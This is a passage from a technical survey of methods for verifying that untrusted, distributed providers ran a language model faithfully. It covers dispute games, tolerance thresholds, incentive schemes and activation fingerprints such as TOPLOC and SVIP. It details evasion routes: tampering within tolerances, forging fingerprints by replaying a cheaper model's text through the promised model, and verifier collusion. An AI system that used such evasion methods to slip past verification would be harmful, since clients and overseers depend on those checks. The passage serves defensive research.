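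Most of these methods give matching bits only on the same type of GPU with the same software, a serious limit for a pipeline of strangers' machines. Cooper and colleagues wrote kernels that give identical bits on three generations of Nvidia GPU for the matrix multiplications in a model's linear layers. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) avoids rounding differences by computing in integers, and its language model's output scores had the same hash on ARM and x86 processors.

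Cankaya instead leaves the provider's software unchanged. Most kernels give the same bits under the same conditions, so the provider only has to record those conditions: the GPU model, the exact weights, how it split the model across GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. A verifier with the same GPU model can then reproduce the run. Splitting the model into pipeline stages made no difference in Cankaya's tests, since passing hidden states from one GPU to the next involves no arithmetic.

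A verifier without the right GPU can use Cankaya's emulator, which imitates every rounding step of four Nvidia GPU types on an ordinary processor. For the attention part of a 4-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values that Cankaya compared. The method fails for kernels in which cores add their results in the order they finish. Cankaya found such kernels only in software for some models with integer-quantized weights.

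### Settling a dispute with one small computation

Running every request with two providers catches the single altered answer that random audits would probably miss. When the providers disagree, somebody has to decide which one is right. If the client had a trusted referee that could re-run the whole request, it could have sent the request there in the first place. Refereed delegation lets a referee with little computing power decide by repeating only one step of the computation.

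Suppose providers A and B each run all five steps of the arithmetic pipeline, starting from 2. A is honest, and B adds 1 at step 3.

1. Both commit to their traces, meaning all their intermediate values. A's values are 3, 6, 3, 9 and 14. B's are 3, 6, 4, 12 and 17.
2. The referee sees that they agree on the input, 2, and disagree on the output, 14 against 17. Somewhere in between, they must have started a step from the same value and ended it with different ones.
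3. The referee asks for the value after step 3. A reveals 3 and B reveals 4, so they first disagreed at step 3 or earlier.
4. The referee asks for the value after step 1, and both reveal 3. It asks for the value after step 2, and both reveal 6. Only step 3 remains.
5. The referee computes 6 minus 3, gets 3, and rules against B.

Each question roughly halves the range, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 questions. B can't change its values during the questioning because it has committed to them. If B had committed to the correct 3 at step 3, it would have had to make a false claim at step 4 or 5 to reach 17, and the referee would have found that false claim instead. In a real model the intermediate values are large tensors, so the providers reveal hashes of them.

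*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a protocol from the company Gensyn, adapts this game to neural networks. It first narrows the dispute to one step of the run and then to one operator within that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The lists of hashes are short enough for both providers to send in full, so the referee finds the first difference directly instead of bisecting.

For the disputed operator, both providers then reveal what kind of operator it is, where its inputs come from, and the hashes of its inputs and outputs. What the referee does next depends on where the two descriptions differ:

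- If the operator or its connections differ, the referee looks up the correct ones in the model's specification.
- If the input hashes differ, the referee traces the input back. A weight has to match the commitment to the weights, and any other input has to match an earlier output on which both providers agreed.
- If the inputs match and only the outputs differ, the referee recomputes the operator.

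Even the last case takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. If at least one provider is honest, its result is accepted, however many dishonest ones there are. This is a much weaker condition than an honest majority, but it can still fail, because no dispute arises if all the providers return the same wrong answer.

The game also requires honest providers' results to match bit for bit, or the referee would rule against one of them over a rounding difference. Verde therefore includes RepOps, a set of kernels that add numbers in a fixed order on all supported hardware. In a matrix multiplication, many cores can compute different output numbers at the same time, but a single core adds the terms of each one in sequence.

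For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 GPU, this nearly doubled the computation needed for inference. Since two providers do the work, the client pays for about four times the original computation. RepOps also supported only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU per provider, while commercial servers usually work with 16 bits or fewer, so the overhead compared with commercial inference was even larger. With Detent, the total would be closer to double the original computation, but both providers and the referee would need the same type of GPU and the same settings.

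### VeriLLM

VeriLLM, the protocol by Wang and colleagues, checks a pipeline whose stages belong to different operators. It tolerates rounding differences, so the operators can use different hardware. A request goes through these steps:

1. The scheduler draws one worker and several verifiers for each stage, using a verifiable random function. The output of such a function looks random but comes with a proof that the scheduler didn't choose it.
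2. The workers generate the reply. Each signs a Merkle root of its hidden states at every token, and the scheduler countersigns and stores the states.
3. When the reply is complete, each verifier receives the recorded inputs of one stage and recomputes that stage's outputs in a single prefill pass. All the stages can go through this at the same time.
4. Each verifier commits to its hidden state for the last token. Only then does it receive the worker's hidden states, compare them with its own and commit to a verdict.
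5. A second random draw picks some positions in the last token's hidden state. The verifiers reveal their numbers at those positions, and a smart contract (a program that runs on a blockchain) compares them, counts the verdicts, and pays or fines the participants.

Because every verifier starts from the recorded input, an error by worker 3 appears only in the check of stage 3.

Checks use the same message formats as ordinary requests, which makes it harder for a verifier to recognize a check and skip it. This disguise works only during prefill. Verifiers never decode, so a worker that receives a single new token to process can tell that the request is live. The comparison afterwards therefore has to deter workers from cheating during decoding.

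For a 7-billion-parameter model with a 512-token prompt and a 128-token reply, a request took 1.37 seconds in total:

| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Inference | 1,278 ms |
| Scheduler relay and signatures | 46 ms |
| Verifiers' prefill | 33 ms |
| Blockchain steps | 15 ms |

The last two rows make up 3.5% of the total. Wang and colleagues also report an overhead of 0.78%, which doesn't match these times but is close to their figure for hashing, signing and random draws alone. The verifiers work in parallel, so the 33 milliseconds measure waiting time. Three verifiers per stage use about three times as much GPU time as one.

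Blockchain fees may be the larger expense. Wang and colleagues put them at about a third of a cent per request. BeeNet, an early version of Lin and Zhang's market, charges 8 cents per million output tokens, or about a thousandth of a cent for a 128-token reply. At these prices, recording the check would cost about 300 times as much as the reply, so a cheap service could afford to record checks for only a sample of requests.

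Wang and colleagues tested VeriLLM against quantization, early termination, forged output and lazy verifiers, and detected each in more than 99.8% of cases. They didn't test a small, deliberate change to a few hidden states. VeriLLM summarizes the differences across all tokens, for example by taking their mean, so it can miss a change at one token even though the verifiers recompute everything.

### Paying workers and verifiers

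Networks of strangers usually rely on deposits to make cheating unprofitable. Lin and Zhang use the worker's unpaid earnings instead, so someone with one GPU and no savings can join. The market holds each payment for $W$ days, and a worker caught cheating loses everything it is still owed.

Suppose a worker earns $r$ per job and does $\lambda$ jobs a day. It then always has about $r\lambda W$ at stake. If the market audits each job with probability $p$, and an audit detects cheating with probability $d$, cheating on one job costs the worker $p\,d\,r\lambda W$ on average. A worker who cheats to save on computing can't save more than the job pays, as long as honest work is profitable. So cheating doesn't pay if

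$$p\,d\,r\lambda W \ge r, \quad\text{which means}\quad p\lambda \ge \frac{1}{dW}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the number of audits per worker per day. With a detection rate of 90% and a seven-day hold, it has to be at least 0.16, which Lin and Zhang double to 0.32 for safety. This minimum doesn't depend on how many jobs the worker does, because a busier worker also has more to lose.

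This reasoning applies only to workers who cheat to cut costs, not to someone who alters an answer for an outside gain. The low audit rate makes such tampering safer for the worker. At 0.32 audits a day, the market checks only about one in 63,000 jobs from a worker who does 20,000 a day.

False alarms also limit the scheme, because an honest worker loses its unpaid earnings if an audit wrongly flags it. Auditing more often increases deterrence and these losses in the same proportion, so changing the audit rate can't make up for an inaccurate check. Lin and Zhang show that if honest workers accept losing at most 1% of their income this way, the false-alarm rate can be at most 1% of the detection rate. VeriLLM's chosen thresholds gave 1.9% false alarms with 99.85% detection. In Lin and Zhang's market, those thresholds would cost honest workers at least 1.9% of their income, unless appeals cleared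 some of the false alarms.

If almost all workers are honest, a verifier can approve everything without checking, almost always be right, and still get paid. This is called the verifier's dilemma. Once enough verifiers stop checking, workers can cheat safely. VeriLLM addresses this in step 5 by requiring verifiers to commit to their computed numbers before revealing them. A verifier who skipped the computation has no numbers to reveal, and committing first prevents it from copying the others.

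Verifiers can still get around this by colluding. The verifier of stage 4 receives the recorded outputs of stage 3 as its input, so it could pass them to the verifier of stage 3, which could commit to them and approve without rerunning the stage.

If a group of verifiers rejects honest work, the worker can appeal once to a larger group. In an example by Wang and colleagues, an accepted worker earns 6 units and a rejected one loses 2. A worker who appeals earns 6 if the appeal succeeds and loses 10 if it fails, so appealing makes sense only for a worker who expects to win. By their formula, a second group of about 58 verifiers decides correctly with 99% probability if 70% of all verifiers are honest. If only 60% are honest, a group of about 230 is enough for the same probability.

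If the group wrongly accepts altered work, the worker has no reason to complain, so one of the verifiers has to demand the second round. Wang and colleagues say that an honest majority across the network is enough, but they also assume at least one honest verifier per task. If 30 of 100 verifiers are dishonest, 2.5% of randomly drawn groups of three will have no honest member.

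## How much numerical difference to accept

When honest machines can't produce identical bits, the verifier has to set a tolerance for how far a hidden state may be from the reference. Any hidden state within that tolerance passes, whether rounding caused the difference or an attacker chose it.

Hidden states vary in size between layers and prompts, so verifiers usually measure the relative distance between the reference $h$ and the worker's vector $h'$:

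$$\frac{\lVert h' - h \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is a vector's length. If $h$ is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, then $(3.03, 4.04)$ and $(3, 4.05)$ are both at a distance of 1%. The first vector is only longer than $h$, and most current models rescale each hidden state to a standard length before using it, so this change has little effect. The second vector also points in a slightly different direction, which rescaling doesn't undo. Two deviations of the same size can therefore affect the output very differently.

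### Too narrow or too wide

If the tolerance is too narrow, the verifier rejects honest workers, and the narrowest workable tolerance depends on the number format. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), also by Yuan and colleagues, found that the probability of the top token varied roughly 5 to 11 times as much between GPU set-ups in BF16 as in FP16, a 16-bit format with three more bits of precision. A tolerance set for FP16 would therefore reject many honest BF16 workers, while one set for BF16 would let an attacker in an FP16 pipeline make changes several times larger than the differences between honest set-ups.

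The size of a single rounding error is a poor guide too. In *TTrace*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe a tool that finds bugs in distributed training by comparing intermediate values with those from a trusted single-device run. They note that rounding errors build up from layer to layer and that different parts of a model use different formats. They therefore run the trusted version twice, changing the input by about one rounding error the second time, and use the difference between the two runs at each layer as that layer's threshold.

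This worked well for bugs, which caused errors around 100 times the size of a BF16 rounding error, while correct distributed runs differed by about one rounding error. The tool detected 11 known bugs and three new ones in widely used training software. But unlike a bug, an attacker who knows the tolerance can choose a vector just inside it.

### TAO

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a system presented at the EuroSys conference, sets a separate tolerance for every operator in the model. The model's owner publishes commitments to the weights, the operators and the tolerances. A provider then runs a request and commits to the input and output. Anyone can re-run the request and challenge the result within a fixed period. If nobody challenges it, the result becomes final.

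TAO has two sorts of tolerance. One follows from IEEE-754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which limits the relative error of each basic operation to $u$, or $2^{-24}$ for 32-bit numbers (FP32). When a computer adds $n$ numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in sequence, the total error is at most

$$\frac{(n-1)u}{1-(n-1)u} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |x_i|.$$

For 8,192 numbers, the fraction is only about 0.0005, but it multiplies the sum of the absolute values. If the numbers are all about 1 in size and have random signs, they mostly cancel and their total is typically around 90, while their absolute values add up to about 8,192. The bound then allows an error of about 4, or more than 4% of the total.

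Real errors are much smaller because some values round up and others down, so the errors partly cancel. Yao and colleagues therefore also give a probabilistic bound, which treats rounding errors as independent and holds with at least 99.93% probability. It grows with the square root of $n$, and in this example it allows an error of about 0.18. They calculate both bounds for one operator at a time, because carrying them through a deep network is impractical.

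The other kind of tolerance is empirical. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia GPU and compared every operator's outputs between every pair of GPUs. For each operator, they recorded percentiles of the differences across its output numbers, including the median, the 90th percentile and the maximum. They took the largest value of each percentile across all GPU pairs and inputs, and tripled it as a safety margin.

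Suppose that in honest runs of some operator, the median difference is at most 1 millionth and the maximum is at most 20 millionths. Tripling these values gives limits of 3 and 60 millionths. A provider that shifts every output number by 50 millionths stays below the maximum limit but exceeds the median limit. To pass, it has to keep at least half of the numbers within 3 millionths of the reference.

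A challenge starts a dispute game like the one in the previous section, except that values only need to match within tolerances. The provider splits the operators into slices and commits to the values at the boundaries. The challenger re-runs the slices and picks the first one whose outputs differ from the provider's by more than the empirical tolerances, thereby accepting all the values before it. They repeat this within the chosen slice. With two slices per round, it takes 11 to 13 rounds to narrow a dispute over a model of 1,000 to 5,000 operators down to a single operator, whose inputs both sides have accepted.

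If any of that operator's outputs is outside the theoretical bound, the provider loses without a vote. If all are inside, a small committee re-runs the operator and votes according to the empirical tolerances, which requires an honest majority. The whole dispute takes the challenger 0.39 to 1.24 times as much work as running the model once.

On the two transformers that Yao and colleagues tested, the empirical tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the theoretical bounds. The software settings that TAO needs increased the FP32 latency of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model, by 0.3%. None of 1,000 honest inputs led to a dispute.

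They also tested an attacker who knows the weights, input and tolerances, and can alter the output of every operator to make the model choose a particular wrong answer. The table gives the highest success rate in any group of targets. BERT-large is an older language model, used here to classify text.

| Tolerance | BERT-large | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 0% | 0% |
| Empirical, loosened threefold | 0% | 0% |
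| Probabilistic bound | 0% | 2.4% |
| Strict worst-case bound | 58.6% | 12.6% |

The theoretical bounds are clearly not enough alone. The zeros for the empirical tolerances are encouraging, but they depend on the attacker's goal. Yao and colleagues drew the target tokens at random from the vocabulary. Their figures imply that on Qwen3-8B the targets typically started about 18 to 26 points behind the leading token's score, and the failed attacks reduced that gap by only about 0.8 points. In other models of similar size, Cooper and colleagues found that the runner-up was within 0.1 points of the leader at about 1% of positions. Changing the token at those positions requires a much smaller shift in scores than TAO's attacker needed. The change would often be harmless, such as replacing a word with a synonym, but it could also turn a "yes" into a "no".

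The tests also used FP32, unlike most commercial servers. A single rounding error in BF16 can be 65,536 times as large as one in FP32, so BF16 would need much wider tolerances, and TAO's attack results may not apply to it.

TAO's system of deposits and fines also relies on these results. Yao and colleagues conclude that targeted tampering loses money because they assume it costs more than the job pays. This again leaves out attackers who gain something beyond the job's payment.

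*The Blind Spots of Detection* (Shi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that deliberate deviations no larger than ordinary hardware variation spoiled the outputs of distributed models, and that existing checks, including TAO's, mostly failed to identify the worker responsible.

### How a small deviation grows

A tolerance at each stage protects the output only if small deviations stay small. Suppose worker 1 in the five-worker pipeline dishonestly alters its output by 0.5%, each later stage doubles the deviation, and the verifier's tolerance is 1.5%.

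| Worker | Distance from an honest run | Distance from the faithful output for the input received |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 0% |
| 3 | 2% | 0% |
| 4 | 4% | 0% |
| 5 | 8% | 0% |

A verifier that compares each output with an honest run first detects a problem at worker 3, which did nothing wrong. Recomputing each stage from the input that stage received shows every worker within tolerance, although the final hidden state is off by 8%.

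The general formula appears in *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026). Let $\delta_j$ be the deviation that stage $j$ introduces, and let $\alpha_j$ be the largest factor by which stage $j$ can multiply a difference in its input. Then for five stages,

$$\text{final deviation} \le \alpha_2\alpha_3\alpha_4\alpha_5\,\delta_1 + \alpha_3\alpha_4\alpha_5\,\delta_2 + \alpha_4\alpha_5\,\delta_3 + \alpha_5\,\delta_4 + \delta_5.$$

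In the example, every $\alpha$ is 2 and only $\delta_1$ is above zero, so the limit is 16 times 0.5%, or 8%. If all five workers deviated by 0.5%, the limit would be 15.5%.

A deviation doubles over a stage of 16 layers if each layer enlarges it by just 4.4%, but ordinary rounding errors don't seem to grow that fast. Jiang and colleagues show that in a newly initialized transformer, the expected error grows roughly in proportion to depth, and their measurements on models of up to 128 layers show a similarly gradual increase. Errors can also shrink in later layers. One bug in the embedding step caused large differences in the first few layers that then faded. Yao and colleagues found no systematic growth with depth.

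But no attacker chose these errors. An attacker can look for a direction that later layers amplify, and the known guarantees for such directions are weak. *Numerical stability analysis of large language models* (Budzinskiy, Fang et al., 2025) explains that the upper bound on how much a transformer can amplify a change is a product with one factor for each attention or feed-forward block, so it can grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own worst-case analysis suggests that stability depends on the size of the weights and on how fast the hidden states grow from layer to layer. A real model may stay far below such bounds, but measuring the numerical noise in honest runs can't show how far below.

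Zamir (2026) proves in *A Note on Non-Composability of Layerwise Approximate Verification for Neural Inference* that layer-by-layer checks with any tolerance above zero can fail for some models. For every network of a simple standard type and every such tolerance, there is another network that computes exactly the same function, but whose final output an attacker can steer to any target within a set range while every layer passes its check.

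The theorem doesn't show that any particular public model has this weakness. It matters most when the party that supplies the model might also want to tamper with it, since two networks that compute the same function get the same benchmark scores. Lim and Yong's proof system permits small approximations in one type of operation. They leave open the related question of whether all the permitted values lead to the same tokens, and nobody has shown that they do.

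### Using the inputs a worker received

Recomputing each stage from the input it received is still the better check. It avoids blaming honest workers and allows a narrower tolerance, because the comparison excludes rounding errors from earlier stages. If rounding errors grow in proportion to depth, recomputing 16 layers produces about a fifth of the noise that builds up over 80. The verifier could then reduce the tolerance from 1.5% to 0.3%, and worker 1's deviation of 0.5% would fail. The attacker could respond by keeping the deviation at 0.3%, which would grow to 4.8% by the end of the pipeline.

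Jiang and colleagues use the same idea to locate bugs. Their tool overwrites the inputs of every part of the model with identical values in both runs, so only the faulty part produces a different output.

Such checks require someone to store the hidden states. In a model the size of Llama-2-70B, a hidden state is 16 KiB, so the outputs of five workers come to 80 KiB per token. A request with 1,000 tokens in its prompt and reply produces about 82 MB of hidden states, compared with a few kilobytes of text. A million such requests a day produce 82 TB. To check one token, the verifier needs the stage's inputs at that token and at all earlier positions, because attention depends on them.

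Workers can store the data only briefly if the system decides right after delivery which jobs to audit, as in Lin and Zhang's market, because they can then immediately delete the data for all the others. TAO's providers initially commit only to the input and output, and produce intermediate values if someone challenges them. This works only if a provider can reproduce its own earlier run, which is probably why TAO requires deterministic software settings even though it tolerates differences between machines.

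### Narrowing the gap

Verifiers could set a separate tolerance for each pair of GPU types. TAO bases its tolerance on the largest difference measured between any two GPUs, so even two identical machines get the tolerance of the least similar pair. In one FP32 set-up, Cooper and colleagues found that the gap between the top two scores typically shifted by 0.000018 between an A100 and an L40S, but by 0.000036 in comparisons with an H100. A tolerance set only for the A100 and L40S could be about half as wide.

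The drawback is that every pair of GPU types has to be calibrated. Four types make 10 pairs, counting pairs of the same type, and 20 types make 210. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that new software can also change the rounding and cause disputes between honest parties. The worker must also report honestly which GPU it uses.

Narrow thresholds help against cost-cutting. For example, Karvonen and colleagues can use activation fingerprints to detect minor quantization errors from a single token. For targeted tampering, honest runs show only how much difference the verifier has to accept. Lim and Yong note that choosing a threshold also requires tests on matched adversarial runs.

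The exact kernels from the previous section remove the need for a tolerance, so even a small deviation fails the check. Higher precision without exact matching makes differences rarer but doesn't rule them out. In Cooper and colleagues' tests, 31 to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of three GPU types in BF16. Computing in FP32 reduced this to at most 0.51%. They found that the share of tokens that noise can flip is proportional to the size of the noise, so ten times the precision gives a tenth as many flips but doesn't guarantee zero.

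Their own kernels cover only the linear layers, so they don't yet make the whole model exact. With these kernels, an A100 and an L40S gave identical top scores at 98.4% of positions. In comparisons with an H100, the scores matched at only 9.6% of positions, because the attention software still rounded differently there. A verifier without an H100 would therefore have to reject nearly all honest work from one, or go back to a tolerance.

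The remaining option is to set the tolerances for the pipeline as a whole. Suppose the verifier wants a final deviation of at most 1% in the doubling example, and allows each worker to contribute a fifth of it. Worker 5 may then deviate by 0.2%, worker 4 by 0.1%, and worker 1 by only 0.0125%. Honest BF16 runs differ by about 0.5%, so no honest worker could meet worker 1's limit. With deviations growing this fast, the pipeline would need a more precise number format.

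In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) do this kind of accounting for an interactive proof, in which a prover convinces a verifier by answering random questions. Both the prover and the verifier may round. The verifier accepts an honest prover if the claimed output is within $\Delta_0$ of the exact one, and with high probability rejects any prover whose error exceeds a larger limit $\Delta$. The proof gives no guarantee for errors between the two limits.

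The protocol turns a claim about the output into a claim about the layer before it, and so on back to the input, which the verifier can check directly. Das and colleagues choose the thresholds in the opposite order, starting from that last check. As a result, an output error above $\Delta$ will, with high probability, leave an error above the threshold at every step, even after the verifier's own rounding. The bits of precision their proof requires grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers, whereas a deployed model's number format doesn't get longer with depth. Their proof also covers only circuits of additions and multiplications, while a language model includes exponentials and divisions.

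## Compact fingerprints of activations

A provider can record a fingerprint, a compressed summary of the activations, instead of storing full hidden states, which would take up 82 TB a day in the previous section's example. A verifier can then compute its own fingerprint and compare the two. Unlike an ordinary hash, a useful fingerprint changes only slightly when the hidden states change slightly, so the verifier can still apply a tolerance.

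### TOPLOC

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, keep only the largest numbers in the last layer's hidden states. This is a sensible choice because rounding errors are small relative to large numbers, whereas a number near zero, left over when large terms cancel, can consist mostly of error. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose hidden states have 4,096 numbers, the provider does the following after every 32 new tokens:

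1. It lines up the 32 hidden states, which makes 131,072 numbers.
2. It picks the 128 numbers furthest from zero and notes their positions.
3. It finds a polynomial that takes the right value at each of those positions, and sends the polynomial's coefficients.

The polynomial stores positions and values together. Suppose the fingerprint has to hold only two numbers, a 3 at position 2 and a 9 at position 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 11. The provider finds the line

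$$p(x) = (2x + 10) \bmod 11,$$

since $p(2)$ is 14 modulo 11, or 3, and $p(5)$ is 20 modulo 11, or 9. It sends only the coefficients 2 and 10. A verifier whose own largest numbers are also at positions 2 and 5 evaluates the line there and recovers 3 and 9. At any other position the line gives a meaningless value, such as 2 at position 7.

The 128 points give 128 coefficients of two bytes each. A position among 131,072 doesn't fit in two bytes, so the provider shortens the positions using a divisor, which takes two more bytes to store. The total is 258 bytes per 32 tokens, compared with 262 KB for the hidden states.

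The verifier runs the prompt and reply through the model in one prefill pass, finds its own 128 largest numbers, and evaluates the provider's polynomial at their positions. It then compares the exponents and mantissas of the two sets of numbers. The exponent of a BF16 number gives its rough size as a power of two, and the mantissa divides the range up to the next power of two into 128 steps. The thresholds are 38 mismatched exponents and, where the exponents match, a mean mantissa difference of 10 steps and a median of 8. Some mismatches are normal because rounding can push a different number into the verifier's top 128. The polynomial then returns a meaningless value at that position, and its exponent will almost certainly be wrong.

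These thresholds are loose. Ten steps are 4 to 8% of a number's size, and 38 mismatches are 30% of the numbers compared.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision. It detected every changed run and raised no false alarms, even when the verifier used a different type of GPU or split the model differently. Their claim of 100% detection is limited to the changes they tested. They acknowledge that the margin for FP8, an 8-bit number format, is small and that subtle changes are hard to detect.

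### TOPLOC in public use

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes using TOPLOC in training a 32-billion-parameter model on GPUs contributed by strangers. The contributors' machines generated answers to math and coding problems, and a trusted cluster trained the model on the answers. A contributor who secretly used a smaller model would have saved money and spoiled the training data.

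Each machine built its fingerprints on the CPU while the GPU kept generating text, which reduced throughput by about 1%. Trusted validators could check a fingerprint up to 100 times as fast as the contributor generated the text. They checked a random subset of the submissions, usually within a minute. If a submission failed, the contributor was fined and removed from the pool.

In INTELLECT-2, each contributor ran the whole model. For SYNTHETIC-2, Prime Intellect split DeepSeek-R1-0528 between contributors and extended the scheme to pipelines as TOPLOC v2. If the final result fails its check, the validator replays the stages in order and fines the worker at the first mismatch. In the five-worker pipeline, stages 1 and 2 would match and stage 3 would not, so the validator would fine worker 3 and clear workers 4 and 5.

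Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports that 1,253 GPUs produced four million reasoning traces in one run, and that checking a proof typically took 1/25 of the compute needed to repeat the inference. The system issued 37 fines, which Prime Intellect reports as a false-positive rate of 0.000925%. That rate is 37 divided by four million, so the company counts every fine as a false alarm. This is good evidence that the check accepts honest work. But if all 37 were false alarms, the check caught no cheating, and the run doesn't show whether any occurred.

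### Activation-DiFR

TOPLOC uses only the largest numbers, whereas Activation-DiFR, a method by Karvonen and colleagues, combines all the numbers in a hidden state into a few. The provider and verifier use a shared random seed to generate the same $k \times D$ matrix $P$, where $D$ is the length of a hidden state. The rows of $P$ are random unit vectors at right angles to each other. The provider sends $f = Pa$ for its hidden state $a$, and the verifier computes $\hat f = P\hat a$ from its own hidden state $\hat a$. The score is the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$.

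The score depends only on the difference $\delta = a - \hat a$, because $f - \hat f = P\delta$. To see how much of the difference remains, imagine adding $D - k$ more directions to the $k$ rows, so that together they form a complete set of axes. The squared length of $\delta$ is the sum of its squared components along all $D$ axes. The axes are random, so each accounts for $1/D$ of that sum on average, and the $k$ rows together account for $k/D$. Taking the square root gives

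$$\lVert P\delta \rVert \approx \sqrt{k/D}\,\lVert \delta \rVert .$$

With 32 rows and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the projection keeps about 9% of a deviation's length. Rounding noise shrinks by the same factor, so a deviation that was ten times the noise is still about ten times the noise. Compression also adds some randomness to the score. With 32 rows, the remaining length typically varies by about an eighth either way, and it varies more with fewer rows. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that random projections approximately preserve distances in this way.

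Karvonen and colleagues measure detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen dishonest batch of tokens scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the noisiest of their three models, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC of 0.9997 from two tokens. Counting only thresholds with a false alarm rate below 1%, the AUC was 0.985 for two tokens and 1.0000 for four. Detecting a key-value cache stored in FP8, a subtler change, took about 16 tokens.

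Karvonen and colleagues also dispute TOPLOC's sensitivity. They say its thresholds, which are the same for every model, miss minor deviations such as quantization, while Jaghouar and colleagues say TOPLOC reliably detects quantized models. The disagreement seems to be more about the thresholds than the fingerprint. When Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on TOPLOC's measurements for each model, it detected 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from a few tokens.

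TOPLOC needed more data than Activation-DiFR for the same accuracy, though. To detect the FP8 cache with an AUC of 0.999 on Llama-3.1-8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 0.63. With Qwen3-30B-A3B running on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32.

### Log-probabilities in place of activations

Fingerprinting hidden states usually requires modifying the serving software. *LOGIC* (Singh, 2025) instead uses the log-probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which most serving programs can already return. LOGIC comes from Inference.net, which runs a network of up to 10,000 GPUs that anyone can join.

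For every token, the provider returns the 20 highest log-probabilities, rounded to the nearest 0.001 and compressed to 25 to 31 bytes, compared with about 8 bytes per token for TOPLOC. The verifier picks ten positions in the reply at random and recomputes the log-probabilities there. It keeps the tokens that appear in both lists, pools the values from all ten positions, and compares the provider's pool with its own using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The test gives a p-value, the probability that two random samples from the same distribution would differ at least this much. The verifier accepts p-values of 0.95 or more.

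In tests with Llama-3.2-3B, honest providers had p-values above 0.999. The p-value was about 0.006 for providers that used a 1-billion-parameter model instead and about 0.15 for those that used FP8. The check took about a second.

The test can miss targeted tampering because it compares two pools of values without regard to which token each value belongs to. If a worker's change to a hidden state swaps the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no", both pools still contain the same values and the p-value stays at 1. Singh also tracks the correlation between paired values, which can reveal the swap, but the stated acceptance rule uses only the p-value. The verifier also checks only ten random positions, so if an attacker alters one token in a 1,000-token reply, the verifier has a 1% chance of checking that position.

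### SVIP

A verifier needs the model's weights and a GPU to use TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR or LOGIC. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, want ordinary users to be able to check a provider without either. A platform that connects users with providers trains several small neural networks for the purpose, and a check then works as follows:

1. The platform gives the user a secret of 48 bits and gives the provider an encoded version of it.
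2. The provider runs the model on the prompt, then feeds the last layer's hidden states and the encoded secret into one of the small networks. It returns the result, a vector of about 4 KB, with the reply.
3. The user computes a label from the prompt and the secret, using a second network.
4. A third network predicts the label from the provider's vector. The user accepts if the prediction is close enough to the label.

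The platform trains the networks only on hidden states from the promised model, so the prediction tends to be wrong for hidden states from another model. The secret is essential because, in a version without one, a provider could compute the label itself and search for a vector that produced it. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time and did not require running a language model.

Across five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters, SVIP wrongly flagged honest providers in 3.0 to 4.4% of queries and accepted a smaller model in at most 2.4%. (Sun and colleagues call the first figure the false negative rate, though a wrongful flag is usually called a false positive.) The check takes under 0.01 seconds. Combining 30 queries reduces both error rates to below one in 100,000, even if each is 5% for a single query. Combining queries works well against a provider that always uses a cheaper model,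 but it doesn't help a client whose one important answer was altered.

With a few hundred prompts under one secret, a provider can also train an adapter that translates a small model's hidden states into convincing imitations of the large model's, so the platform has to replace each secret after 400 to 600 prompts. A provider could instead pose as a user, collect many secrets with their encoded versions, and learn to decode new ones. Sun and colleagues recommend retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, because no such attack had reached a 50% success rate by then. That standard is lenient, since the same attacks already recovered between 12 and 40% of new secrets.

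SVIP also uses only the hidden states of the prompt, so a provider could run the promised model on the prompt, return a valid vector, and generate the reply with a different model.

### What a match proves

As with any prefill check, matching fingerprints for a whole reply are evidence that the hidden states are correct for the text, but not that the promised model chose the text. Karvonen and colleagues call the first property reconstructability and the second generation authenticity.

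A provider that runs every stage can easily exploit the difference. It adds $v$ to the hidden states, generates the altered reply, then runs the unaltered model over the finished text in a single prefill pass and sends the fingerprints from that pass. The verifier does the same computation on the same text, so the fingerprints match as well as an honest provider's would.

The cost-cutting provider described earlier, which writes the reply with a small model and then runs the promised model over it once, passes verification in the same way. It can still save money because the promised model only does a prefill pass, which is several times as fast as decoding. If the small model costs a tenth as much as honest generation and the prefill pass costs a quarter as much, the provider saves 65%. This saving leaves an incentive to cheat, contrary to Karvonen and colleagues' argument that having to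 run the correct model removes it.

Singh presents LOGIC as a solution to this problem and incorrectly criticizes TOPLOC for checking only the prefill phase. TOPLOC's fingerprints also cover the hidden states of generated tokens. LOGIC catches a provider that returns the small model's log-probabilities, but the provider can avoid detection by recomputing them with the promised model before sending them. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) therefore classifies both TOPLOC and LOGIC as proving only reconstructability.

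INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked each token's probability under the promised model. Most tokens have a probability near 1 if that model wrote the text, but if a smaller model wrote it, a second cluster appears near 0, at tokens the promised model would hardly ever have picked. The validators also required the token that ends a reply to have a probability above 0.1, since a contributor could save work by stopping early.

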